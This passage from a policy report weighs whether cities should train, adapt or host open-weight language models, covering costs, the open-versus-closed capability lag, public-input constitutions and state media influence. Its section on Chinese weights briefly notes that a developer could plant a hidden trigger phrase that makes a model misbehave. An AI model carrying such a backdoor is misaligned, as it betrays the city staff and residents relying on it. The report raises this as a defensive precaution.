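City figures disagreed publicly about who had paid for the model. Eduardo Cavaliere, elected vice-mayor in 2024, wrote that it had been trained in Rio with public funding over the past year. Rafael Coelho, apparently a member of the project, replied that the team had spent no public money and had traded old training code for computing credits. Mobile Time had earlier reported that the previous generation cost R$500,000, roughly $100,000. AkitaOnRails considers that far too little for serious training at this scale and thinks the accounts may refer to different things.

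The company's own accounts fit Coelho's version a little better. IplanRio's *Relatório Anual de Gestão do Exercício de 2025* (2026), which covers about half of the year Cavaliere mentioned, lists no spending on training a language model and none at all under the budget line for digital government. But the model was not free even on Coelho's account. If city employees wrote the code that the team traded for credits, taxpayers had already paid for it, and the city could have traded it for something else.

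The same report undercuts the talk of independence, because its main example of AI in use runs on Google's Gemini. The tool checks the school system's invoices. Staff used to examine about 80,000 of them by hand each month. Gemini was probably a sensible choice, but its use suggests that the city's own departments did not yet need a Rio model.

IplanRio had 202 permanent systems analysts at the end of 2025, down from 298 in 2003. It last held a recruitment exam for them in 2008 and plans no more, although it also employs people from outside its permanent staff. A company in that position can download and merge models, but training one from scratch would be harder.

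### What training and adapting cost

Switzerland gives the best idea of what it costs to train a model from scratch. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, began with more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs from the body that funds the federal universities. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the chip time alone is worth more than $25 million. Apertus used only part of these resources, because the initiative also supports other research, but the figures leave out professors' salaries and the cost of later versions.

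Merging costs almost nothing by comparison and takes very little computing. Someone has to download several hundred gigabytes of files, run a script that averages them, and test the result. Most of the work is choosing the proportions.

Distilling a model with 397 billion parameters falls somewhere in between. The developer has to run two very large models at once and adjust one of them many times. The city has not published what its version cost, or shown that it finished one.

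Post-training for a narrow task is much cheaper. Data & Society thinks local governments could collect 1,000 sentence pairs. If Boston trained a model on that many, with 100 tokens per pair and ten passes through the set, the model would process 1 million tokens, or one 15-millionth of the number used to train Apertus. Even with a generous allowance for testing and failed attempts, the computing would cost less than the translators. At an assumed 20 cents a word, translating 1,000 sentences of 25 words would cost $5,000, and the city would then have to pay Creole speakers to judge the results.

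A bigger model costs more per token to adapt, but a million tokens is so little for any model that size changes the total only slightly. Size matters far more for hosting, because the city pays for that every day.

### The three compared

| | Apertus | ALIA | Rio 3.5 Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public owner | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | The city's IT company |
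| Method | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | Merged from Nex and Qwen; the city says it also trained a version |
| Cost | Over 10 million chip-hours and 20 million francs for the wider programme | Unclear; used part of a €150 million supercomputer | Disputed; about R$500,000 reported for the previous generation |
| Openness | Weights, code and scripts that rebuild the training data | Weights | Weights, at first without full credit; the ingredients' training data are secret |
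| Capability | About a year behind similar open-weight models at release; good at Romansh | Probably no closer to the leaders than Apertus | Probably the strongest of the three, but the city withdrew its scores |
| Users | A canton's translators, a newsroom, researchers, Swisscom | Trials announced at the tax agency and for family doctors | Many downloads; city uses planned |

The cheapest of the three models was probably also the most capable, because Rio started from the work of two well-funded laboratories. This is a strong argument against a city training its own model. The Swiss spent more, and in return they know what went into their model and get better results in languages that nobody else had given much attention.

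Ticino's position is the closest to Boston's. The canton wanted private translation of official documents and didn't need to train a model, because federal institutions had already trained one and given it away. Massachusetts could do the same for its cities, and it could start from Apertus. Anyone can search Apertus's training data for Cape Verdean Creole before spending money on adapting the model.

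## Hosting an open-weight model: measured cost and capability

Most governments that want their own model will, like Ticino, run one that someone else trained. They need to know how good the open-weight models are and what it costs to run one.

### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail private ones, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading private model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. A private model had first reached that score on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

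The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Raschka puts several of the main open releases since 2024 at roughly two to six months behind at launch.

The lag also depends on the test. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, average it over many kinds of task for the research group Epoch AI. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, do the same for cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a somewhat smaller gap with slightly older models and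 says the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by how long a task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work.

| What the test covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months (best American model: 6) | Raschka |
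| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Long tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Furniture assembly photos, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

A city's own lag will usually be longer than any of these, because it has to test a model before using it and then keeps it for a while. Suppose a city downloads a model that is three months behind, spends two months testing it and replaces it a year later. Its staff start five months behind and end 17 months behind, for an average of 11. If the city replaced the model every three months, the average would be six and a half. How often a city updates its model therefore matters more than the gap between open and private models. A vendor's customers get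 new models automatically, but before they have tested them.

### Which city tasks the lag affects

For most office work, a lag of a few months hardly matters. The best private models of last summer were already good at summarising planning applications and sorting complaints about potholes. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that they will take a growing share of repetitive automation and back-office work, which is a lot of what a city does.

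The lag matters more for long tasks that a model does on its own, such as rewriting an old billing system. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is probably too generous, because the underlying measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and a city needs more reliable results than that.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case for paying for a private model. Open models can already help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A city that defends itself with the same model is using one that is six or seven months behind the private models it could buy. It could pay for a private model and still keep its own by using a gateway, software that sends each request to whichever model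 suits it. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) describes a gateway at a university that runs open-weight models on its own machines and wants to avoid depending on any single vendor.

None of these tests covers Cape Verdean Creole. An open model could be much worse than a private one at Creole, or better, as Apertus was better than Llama at Romansh. Boston would have to test the models on its own letters and have its own Creole readers check the results.

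### Relying on Chinese weights

The strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Rio's model was a blend of two of them. The CUNY AI Lab compares the prices and scores of four open models that the City University of New York could use, all from Chinese companies.

A downloaded copy on a city's computers does not send anything to China, and Moonshot can't read, change or withdraw it. If the city used Moonshot's online service instead, residents' text would go to the company.

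The risks come from what the developer trained into the model. Chinese models tend to follow their government's line on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square killings. This doesn't matter for a parking notice, but it is a defect in a library's homework helper. Further training can correct it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer such questions and published the result.

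Chinese models may also have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. A city that offered such a model to the public would have to add its own filters, but weak safeguards barely matter for a tool that only translates official letters. The developer of any downloaded model, Chinese or not, could also hide a trigger that makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and testing cannot rule this out. A sensible precaution is to give a translation model no access to the city's other systems.

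Political restrictions could also limit which models a city can host. In 2025 several states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. Whether such an order also covers a copy of the weights on a city server depends on its wording. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. If Chinese models became illegal, a city could switch to Amazon's Ergo and lose about three months of capability. That loss would be modest if the city had kept its own data and tests and could adapt the new model quickly.

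### The break-even formula

A vendor charges for each token that a model reads or writes. A city that hosts a model pays most of its costs whether anyone uses it or not. Hosting becomes cheaper once the city uses enough tokens to spread those fixed costs:

break-even volume = *F* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

*F* is the yearly fixed cost of hosting, *p* is the vendor's price per million tokens, and *c* is the city's cost, mostly electricity, of processing another million tokens. If *F* is $100,000, *p* is $5 and *c* is $1, the city breaks even at 25 billion tokens a year. If *p* is below *c*, hosting costs more than buying from the vendor at any volume.

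The hardware needs enough fast memory to hold the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If K3.1 Pro is the same size and each parameter takes half a byte, it needs about 1,400 gigabytes. That is more than half the memory of a server with eight of the larger AI chips, which have about 288 gigabytes each. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

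Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much.

### A city of 5,000 staff

The calculation below is for a hypothetical city with 5,000 employees that wants a general assistant as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. All the figures in it are assumptions except the prices above.

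| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 2,000 staff each make 20 requests on 250 working days | 10 million requests a year |
| Length of a request | 1,500 tokens read, 500 written | 20 billion tokens a year |
| Servers | Two, so that one can fail, at $400,000 each, replaced after four years | $200,000 a year |
| Space, repairs and support | 10% of the purchase price each year | $80,000 a year |
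| Engineers | Two, at $200,000 each including benefits | $400,000 a year |
| Running cost | $0.20 per million tokens | $4,000 a year |

The fixed cost *F* is $680,000 a year. With three tokens read for each one written, Opus 5.5 costs an average of $8 per million tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro each cost $4.

| Alternative to hosting | Price per million tokens | The city's yearly bill | Break-even volume |
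|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8 | $160,000 | 87 billion tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4 | $80,000 | 179 billion tokens |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from a commercial host | $4 | $80,000 | 179 billion tokens |

Hosting would cost this city $684,000 a year. The city would have to use more than four times as many tokens for hosting to match the cost of Opus 5.5, and about nine times as many to match the two cheaper models. The two servers might not be able to handle that much work, in which case the break-even volume would be higher.

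The comparison with a commercial host is the most informative because both run the same model. The $4 is Moonshot's own price, and the table assumes that an American host would charge the same. The commercial host is cheaper because its servers are in use for more of the day. City staff work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the city's servers are almost idle three quarters of the time, while a commercial host can also serve customers in other time zones.

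Staff are the biggest cost, so even with donated servers that cost nothing to maintain, the city would need 51 billion tokens a year to match Opus 5.5 on cost. Only much heavier use would make hosting competitive, and that could well happen if city employees move from asking questions to running AI agents for hours at a time.

A smaller model would need less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on consumer graphics cards match the best private models within a year, which is probably good enough for routine letters. With two $50,000 machines and half an engineer's time, hosting would cost about $135,000 a year, slightly less than using Opus 5.5. But commercial hosts also sell access to less capable models cheaply. The CUNY AI Lab found DeepSeek V4 Pro priced at $0.87 per million output tokens in July 2026. Even if the city paid the same rate for input tokens, its bill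 would be $17,400.

Computing for the Creole translator alone would cost little. If Boston translated 100,000 pages a year, at 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per page, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $1,200 a year. Creole may break into more tokens than English does, which could double that. Either amount is far less than the cost of the people who check the translations.

### Sharing one installation

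Several cities could share the servers and engineers, much as small public utilities share power plants through joint action agencies. The GovAI Coalition, which San José founded so that members could question vendors together, would be a natural place to find partners. Some public body would still have to own the machines and employ the staff.

The next table repeats the calculation for groups of identical cities. It assumes that demand in the busiest hours is twice the working-day average, that one server can process 20,000 tokens a second, and that the group always keeps one spare server.

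| | One city | Ten cities | Thirty cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a year | 20 billion | 200 billion | 600 billion |
| Servers | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Engineers | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total yearly cost | $684,000 | $1.4 million | $2.3 million |
| Cost per city | $684,000 | $140,000 | $77,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, per city | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Kimi from a commercial host, per city | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

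Sharing among ten cities cuts the cost by about 80% and makes hosting slightly cheaper than using Opus 5.5. Matching a commercial host's price takes nearly thirty cities of this size, with 150,000 employees in total. Most of the saving comes from sharing one team of engineers. Sharing does much less to reduce idle time, because cities in the same region work at the same time.

California's colleges share machines through CENIC AIR, a network that had 1,044 graphics chips at more than 20 campuses by March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026). Each college buys and houses its own equipment, while the centre and CENIC, a nonprofit that runs the state's research and education network, handle operations. A group of cities could copy this if its members wanted to keep their data on their own premises and share only the expertise.

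Public bodies can also share a service by having one of them run it and sell it to the rest. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT is Here and Ready to Help* explains that the university runs its assistant as a paid service for the University of California, Berkeley, San Diego State and others, under each customer's own brand. This avoids the work of setting up a joint body, but customers have less say than members of one would.

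A shared installation would be less stable than a joint power agency because its members could leave more easily. Towns that buy power together have captive customers and can promise to pay for decades. A city can move its staff to a commercial host in a week, and if five of the ten cities left, the cost for the other five would rise sharply.

### Why universities report savings

Public universities that run their own AI services mostly say they save money, which seems to contradict these results. The California Community Colleges want $21 million from the state for a more independent AI network that their proposal says would be a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", as the Santa Barbara Independent reported in *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The $21 million is part of a $195 million AI request for the 2027–28 budget (Spitalniak,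 *California Community Colleges wants AI funded to tune of $195M*, 2026). *Why are California universities building data centers?* (Whalen, 2026) also notes that an in-house system can be cheaper in the long run.

This is because universities compare hosting with subscriptions. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month for ChatGPT's education version and $30 for a more advanced one. At $10 a month for every employee, the imaginary city would pay $600,000 a year, nearly as much as hosting would cost. At $30 it would pay $1.8 million. A subscription costs the same whether someone uses the assistant twice a year or all day, whereas per-token pricing charges only for use. Most of the saving therefore comes from giving up subscriptions, which a university can do without owning any machines.

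Boise State University built its own assistant on rented Amazon services and pays for what its users consume. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that sells those services, says this costs less than $3 per user per month and saves more than 80% compared with $7.2 million a year for individual subscriptions. The $7.2 million appears to assume $20 a month for 30,000 people, a retail price that no large university would pay. Compared with the University of California's $10 minimum, the saving is about 70%.

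The City University of New York has about 225,000 degree-seeking students on 25 campuses. Its AI Lab runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models, which it buys through Amazon, Cloudflare and the reseller OpenRouter. In July 2026, the Lab's open models cost $0.87 to $4.40 per million output tokens, while the best-known private models cost $12 to $30. The best open model scored 91.2 on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 94.3 for the best private model, and 62.1 on a software test, compared with 69.2. The Lab notes that no benchmark yet shows whether an open model is as useful across all of a university's work.

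This arrangement gives a public body much of what hosting would, although Amazon owns the computers. If Amazon stops offering a model, the Lab can buy access to the same one elsewhere. A city could even own a modified model this way. Post-training for a narrow task can produce an adapter, a small file of changes to a standard open model, and some commercial hosts will run a customer's adapter on machines shared with other customers. A fully retrained model would need its own machines, so the city would again pay for idle hours.

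The universities that do host tend to have a supercomputing centre already. UC San Diego runs its assistant with help from one, and its IT staff told the research group Ithaka that they pay no licence or token fees but had to spend more on hardware at the start (Ithaka S+R's *How Can Universities Create AI Tools for their Communities?*). At Purdue University, Karunai Kiri Ragavan, Muthukumar and Ahmad describe two services that offer more than ten open models to over 1,000 users on the university's own machines, and argue that the approach is cost-effective. That may well be true for an institution that already has the engineers and the machine room. Similarly, most of the stronger municipal fibre networks grew out of city electric utilities.

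### What the extra money buys

Hosting Kimi would cost a single city about $600,000 a year more than renting it. If ten cities shared the hosting, each would pay about $60,000 a year more. This extra cost is best understood as the price of keeping data and machines under the city's own control.

Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, values that control. Cal State's contract forbids OpenAI to train on student data, but Hayward still worries "that somehow it's going to leak", as Whalen reports. An in-house system prevents leaks through a vendor, but hackers regularly break into city computers, and a commercial host probably has better security staff than a city of 5,000 employees. Hosting makes most sense for records that should stay off other people's machines by law or common sense, such as police interviews or child protection files. A city could host a small model for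 those records and rent models for everything else.

Hayward also concedes that in-house tools are less intuitive and need more skilful prompting. If staff find the city's assistant awkward, they will use ChatGPT on their phones, and the city will get neither the savings nor the control.

### Discounted vendor contracts

Vendors can also make hosting look expensive by cutting their prices. Cal State's contracts with OpenAI run through 2029 and cost roughly $56 million. That is $2 to $4 a month for each of about half a million students and staff, depending on how many years the figure covers. At $3, the hypothetical city would pay $180,000 a year, about a quarter of what hosting alone would cost. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. California made discounted deals with Anthropic in June 2026 and OpenAI in December, and São Paulo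 has one with OpenAI.

A city should usually accept a good discount, but it should assume the discount will end. A company that sells to universities and governments below its normal price presumably hopes that people will get used to the product. By the time the contract expires, staff will have built their work around the product, and the vendor can charge more.

A city can protect itself from this without owning servers. It can keep its prompts, data and tests in a form that works with any model, and run a few services on a commercially hosted open model so that switching is realistic. Unlike a town's threat to buy out its electric company, a threat to switch models costs very little, because the alternative is already on sale.

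Residents can't tell whether a discounted deal is good value if they can't see its price, length or renewal conditions. In November 2026 the University of California announced another ChatGPT deal before it had finalised the purchase terms. It disclosed this only after CalMatters reporters had repeatedly asked for the agreement. Cities that pool their contracts, as the GovAI Coalition pools questions to vendors, could at least compare what each pays.

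### Fibre lasts and AI doesn't

Cities usually borrow for fibre over 20 to 25 years, which is roughly how long the cables last. AI equipment loses its value much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests at different dates, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used similar data and found that costs fell five- to ten-fold a year, which is slower but supports the same conclusion.

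Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even at the slower rate, the imaginary city could buy today's Opus 5.5 quality a year from now for about $1.70 per million tokens instead of $8. Its break-even volume would rise from 87 billion tokens to about 450 billion, with no change to its own servers.

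This overstates the problem a little, because a city that owns servers benefits from some of the same progress. Much of the fall in vendors' prices comes from better models, and when a developer publishes a small model that matches last year's large one, the city can run it on its existing machines. Chips improve more slowly. Roodman and Bye's comparison implies that the price of computing power falls by roughly a third each year, so after four years a new server would do the same work for less than a fifth of the price. Some of the fall may also be temporary, if vendors are selling at a loss to win customers.

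A long bond is therefore the wrong way to pay for AI servers. Suppose the city borrows $800,000 for its two servers at 4% interest. It would pay $59,000 a year over 20 years, compared with $220,000 a year over four. The lower payments would tempt a council facing an election, but when the servers wore out after four years, the city would still owe $686,000 on them and have to borrow again to replace them.

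| Asset | Rough useful life | Suitable way to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre cables | 20 to 25 years | Long bond |
| Building, power supply and cooling for servers | Decades | Long bond, if the city would use them anyway |
| AI servers | About four years | Annual budget, or a lease of four years at most |
| Downloaded model | Often less than a year | Nothing to pay for |
| The city's own language data and tests | Many years, with upkeep | Annual budget or a grant |

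Waiting is also more useful with AI than it was with fibre. A city that rents AI for a year and then reconsiders hosting its own model will find better models and cheaper machines, and will know how many tokens its staff use, which the whole cost calculation depends on. A town that put off laying fibre for a year paid about the same for it later and went without good internet in the meantime.

A city that wants to own something lasting should spend its money on data. Boston's 1,000 pairs of Creole and English sentences, and a set of real letters with translations that Creole speakers have approved, would be useful with this year's model and later ones.

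## Surveys and experiments on whether a model can reflect residents' views

Boston could own a translation model, the servers and the language data, and the model could still answer in ways most residents dislike. Owning the weights lets a city change a model, but someone still has to find out what residents want. Cominassi and Bani warn in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that a taxpayer-funded model can still be "shaped by whoever builds it". So far, private companies have done much of the work on consulting the public about how a model should behave.

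### From opinions to behaviour

Organisers gather opinions and turn them into a short list of written principles, often called a constitution. A developer then trains the model to follow the list and tests whether its behaviour has changed as intended.

The best-known training method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes each principle as an instruction, such as "choose the response that is most respectful". The model writes two answers to a question, and a language model acting as judge picks the one that fits the principle better. After many thousands of these comparisons, the developer trains the model to write more answers like the ones the judge picked. Because people don't have to read each answer, changing the principles takes little more than running this stage of training again.

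### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried the whole process in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily in race. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. About 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT at the time, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

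Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as "the AI should report illegal activity".

To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement on what they call group-aware consensus:

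score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement that one group rejects gets a low score, however popular it is with the other group. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which meant about 85% of each group had to agree. They then merged similar ideas into 75 principles, which Anthropic (2023) published alongside its own.

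About half of the public's ideas matched Anthropic's. The public's version gave more weight to objectivity and to accessible answers for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often described bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained two copies of a model in exactly the same way, one on each constitution.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
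|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (margin of error about 9) | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

The public's constitution did not make the model less capable, and it seems to have made the model less biased. People also compared the two models for harm, but the paper labels that rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap was small, and raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

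The political result is the most useful for a city. The model trained on the public's principles matched the public's opinions slightly less well, probably because participants had asked for impartiality and the model declined to take sides more often. A resident who asks a city chatbot about a ballot measure probably wants the arguments on each side, not the average resident's vote. A good test should therefore measure whether the model behaves as residents want, even if that means it doesn't express their opinions.

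Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, but they give examples that suggest some effect. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. When *C3AI* (2025) came out, researchers had still not tested how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

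### What the companies did next

The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff led the writing of the much longer constitution published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the help of outside reviewers.

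For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made changes based on some of the disagreements. They ranked possible answers and rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. They could also write their own criteria, but OpenAI explains that nobody else saw or rated these. Unlike on Polis, a new idea therefore could not win other people's support.

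*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that Anthropic's constitution puts Anthropic at the top. It argues that a very thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them, and that legislatures, not a chief executive, should decide whether AI may choose bombing targets.

This is a good argument about who should have the final say, but it doesn't show that a government's model would be closer to what people want. Any owner can run a survey, and Anthropic can afford bigger ones than a city can. It polled 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for Anthropic's Public Record, a survey of public attitudes to AI. The advantage of public ownership is that a council can pass an ordinance committing it to use the result, and residents can vote out councillors who ignore it. The people who wrote the 2023 principles had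 no such power over Anthropic.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus, Switzerland's public model, wrote a constitution for it called the Swiss AI Charter. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's technical report, the charter's 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. One article requires the model to keep humans in control, and another requires it to be open about trade-offs between values. The researchers wrote the articles and then asked residents whether they agreed, so Swiss residents had less influence on the text than the Americans in Anthropic's experiment.

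The researchers recruited 163 Swiss residents through a paid survey website and a university laboratory, and used answers from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Each person read the Charter's articles in random order and rated how far a chatbot should follow them, from "always" to "definitely not". Agreement averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on giving professional advice. The researchers took this as evidence that the Charter captures shared Swiss values.

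The reported 97.3% agreement leaves out people who answered "neutral" or "unsure". When they are included, about 91% agreed. The 11 separate figures average 96.4%, slightly less than the reported figure.

A bigger problem is that few people would oppose these principles. The article on response quality, for example, asks for clear, accurate and useful answers. In the main question, people never had to choose between two good things or between rival versions of an article, so a charter from almost any country might have scored just as well. Residents also ranked the articles by importance and put collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss, near the bottom.

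The developers used a model to sort about 453,000 training questions into ordinary and controversial ones, and applied the Charter only to the 16% classified as controversial. The distinction is blurry. When volunteers from the two universities sorted a sample by hand, they agreed unanimously on only 52% of the questions.

A version of Alibaba's Qwen then scored answers to the controversial questions from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter. A Chinese model therefore judged which answers best fit Swiss values, though its instructions included the full Charter. The developers checked the judge on answers they had deliberately made worse using Qwen, which can't show whether Swiss residents would agree with its scores. Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, says that several open-weight models now do the judging, still "without direct human feedback",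 and that the Charter reflects "our current view".

The developers' benchmarks for Apertus cover knowledge, reasoning, programming, bias and toxic language. None measures how well the model follows the Charter, so the 97.3% reflects residents' opinion of the Charter, not the model's behaviour. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that journalists have since found Apertus reproduces biases seen in large commercial models. Despite its public ownership, the larger Apertus also scored lower than Meta's Llama 3.3 on the developers' own test of Swiss knowledge, with 67.2% against 74.3%.

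The Swiss team plans to open the Charter to wider participation, but EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the announcement of the latest version, mentions neither the Charter nor public consultation. The researchers got their first direct feedback from everyday use through Proton, a private Swiss technology firm that added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant in September (Anchisi, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, 2026). That feedback should help the team fix mistakes, but Proton's customers are not a sample of Swiss residents.

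### Boston's missing language

A city can't learn much from residents' opinions of a model that doesn't understand their language. Google's translation tools left out Cape Verdean Creole, which 40,000 people in greater Boston speak, even though the city has to offer voting and its 311 service for non-emergency requests in that language.

Training a model on Creole is difficult because there is little data. The Swiss team gathered 46,923 examples in six varieties of Romansh, whereas local governments might manage 1,000 sentence pairs in Creole. Some of the Romansh examples were dictionary entries, and some were exercises in telling the varieties apart. Boston could copy this approach, since dictionary entries are cheaper to collect than full sentences. The city could also reuse letters it has already paid people to translate.

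Cape Verdean Creole differs from island to island, and schools in Cape Verde have mostly taught people to write in Portuguese. Boston would therefore have to choose which variety of Creole to collect or try to cover several. A translation model trained only on the Santiago variety might sound foreign to someone from São Vicente. City engineers can't settle this with test scores, because the scores depend on whose translations the engineers treat as correct.

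Data & Society recommends letting speakers of the language write translation pairs and share control of the result. Its example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, whose licence requires consent and joint decisions about how others use the language data. The institute's proposed governing board would get training, help choose which city services to test the model on, and advise on how to collect complaints.

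Te Hiku Media is neither a city nor a large technology company, so this kind of control doesn't depend on government ownership. Creole speakers could own the data through a community organisation and license it to Boston. They could withdraw the data if a later mayor wanted to use it for something they opposed, such as immigration enforcement, but existing copies of a model trained on it would still work.

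### When governments shape the answers

Officials who control a model could make it favour the government. Much of the evidence on this comes from models that the governments concerned don't own. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how government-controlled news affects models through their training data.

They first searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

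They then further trained separate copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese text, on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy.

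Commercial models showed a similar pattern. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models asked in that language gave more flattering answers about the country's government if its press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated this test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

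The Llama experiment shows clearly that such text can change a model's answers. How much such text has changed commercial models is less certain, because their developers keep the training data secret and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

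Small languages may be more exposed, because one source can supply much of the available text. In Uyghur, state media accounts for up to 17.8% of the web text that developers use for training, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). There is so little Cape Verdean Creole online that Boston's own letters could make up much of a model's training text in the language, and a model that learned it from the housing department's letters might describe the department favorably. The effect would probably be weaker than in the Llama experiment, since city notices on subjects like rubbish collection are less political than party newspapers.

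Governments also influence models directly without owning them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive answers. Private owners can steer models too. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had pushed the chatbot towards a particular political topic. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that, across many models, where a developer is based affects a model's judgements of political figures.

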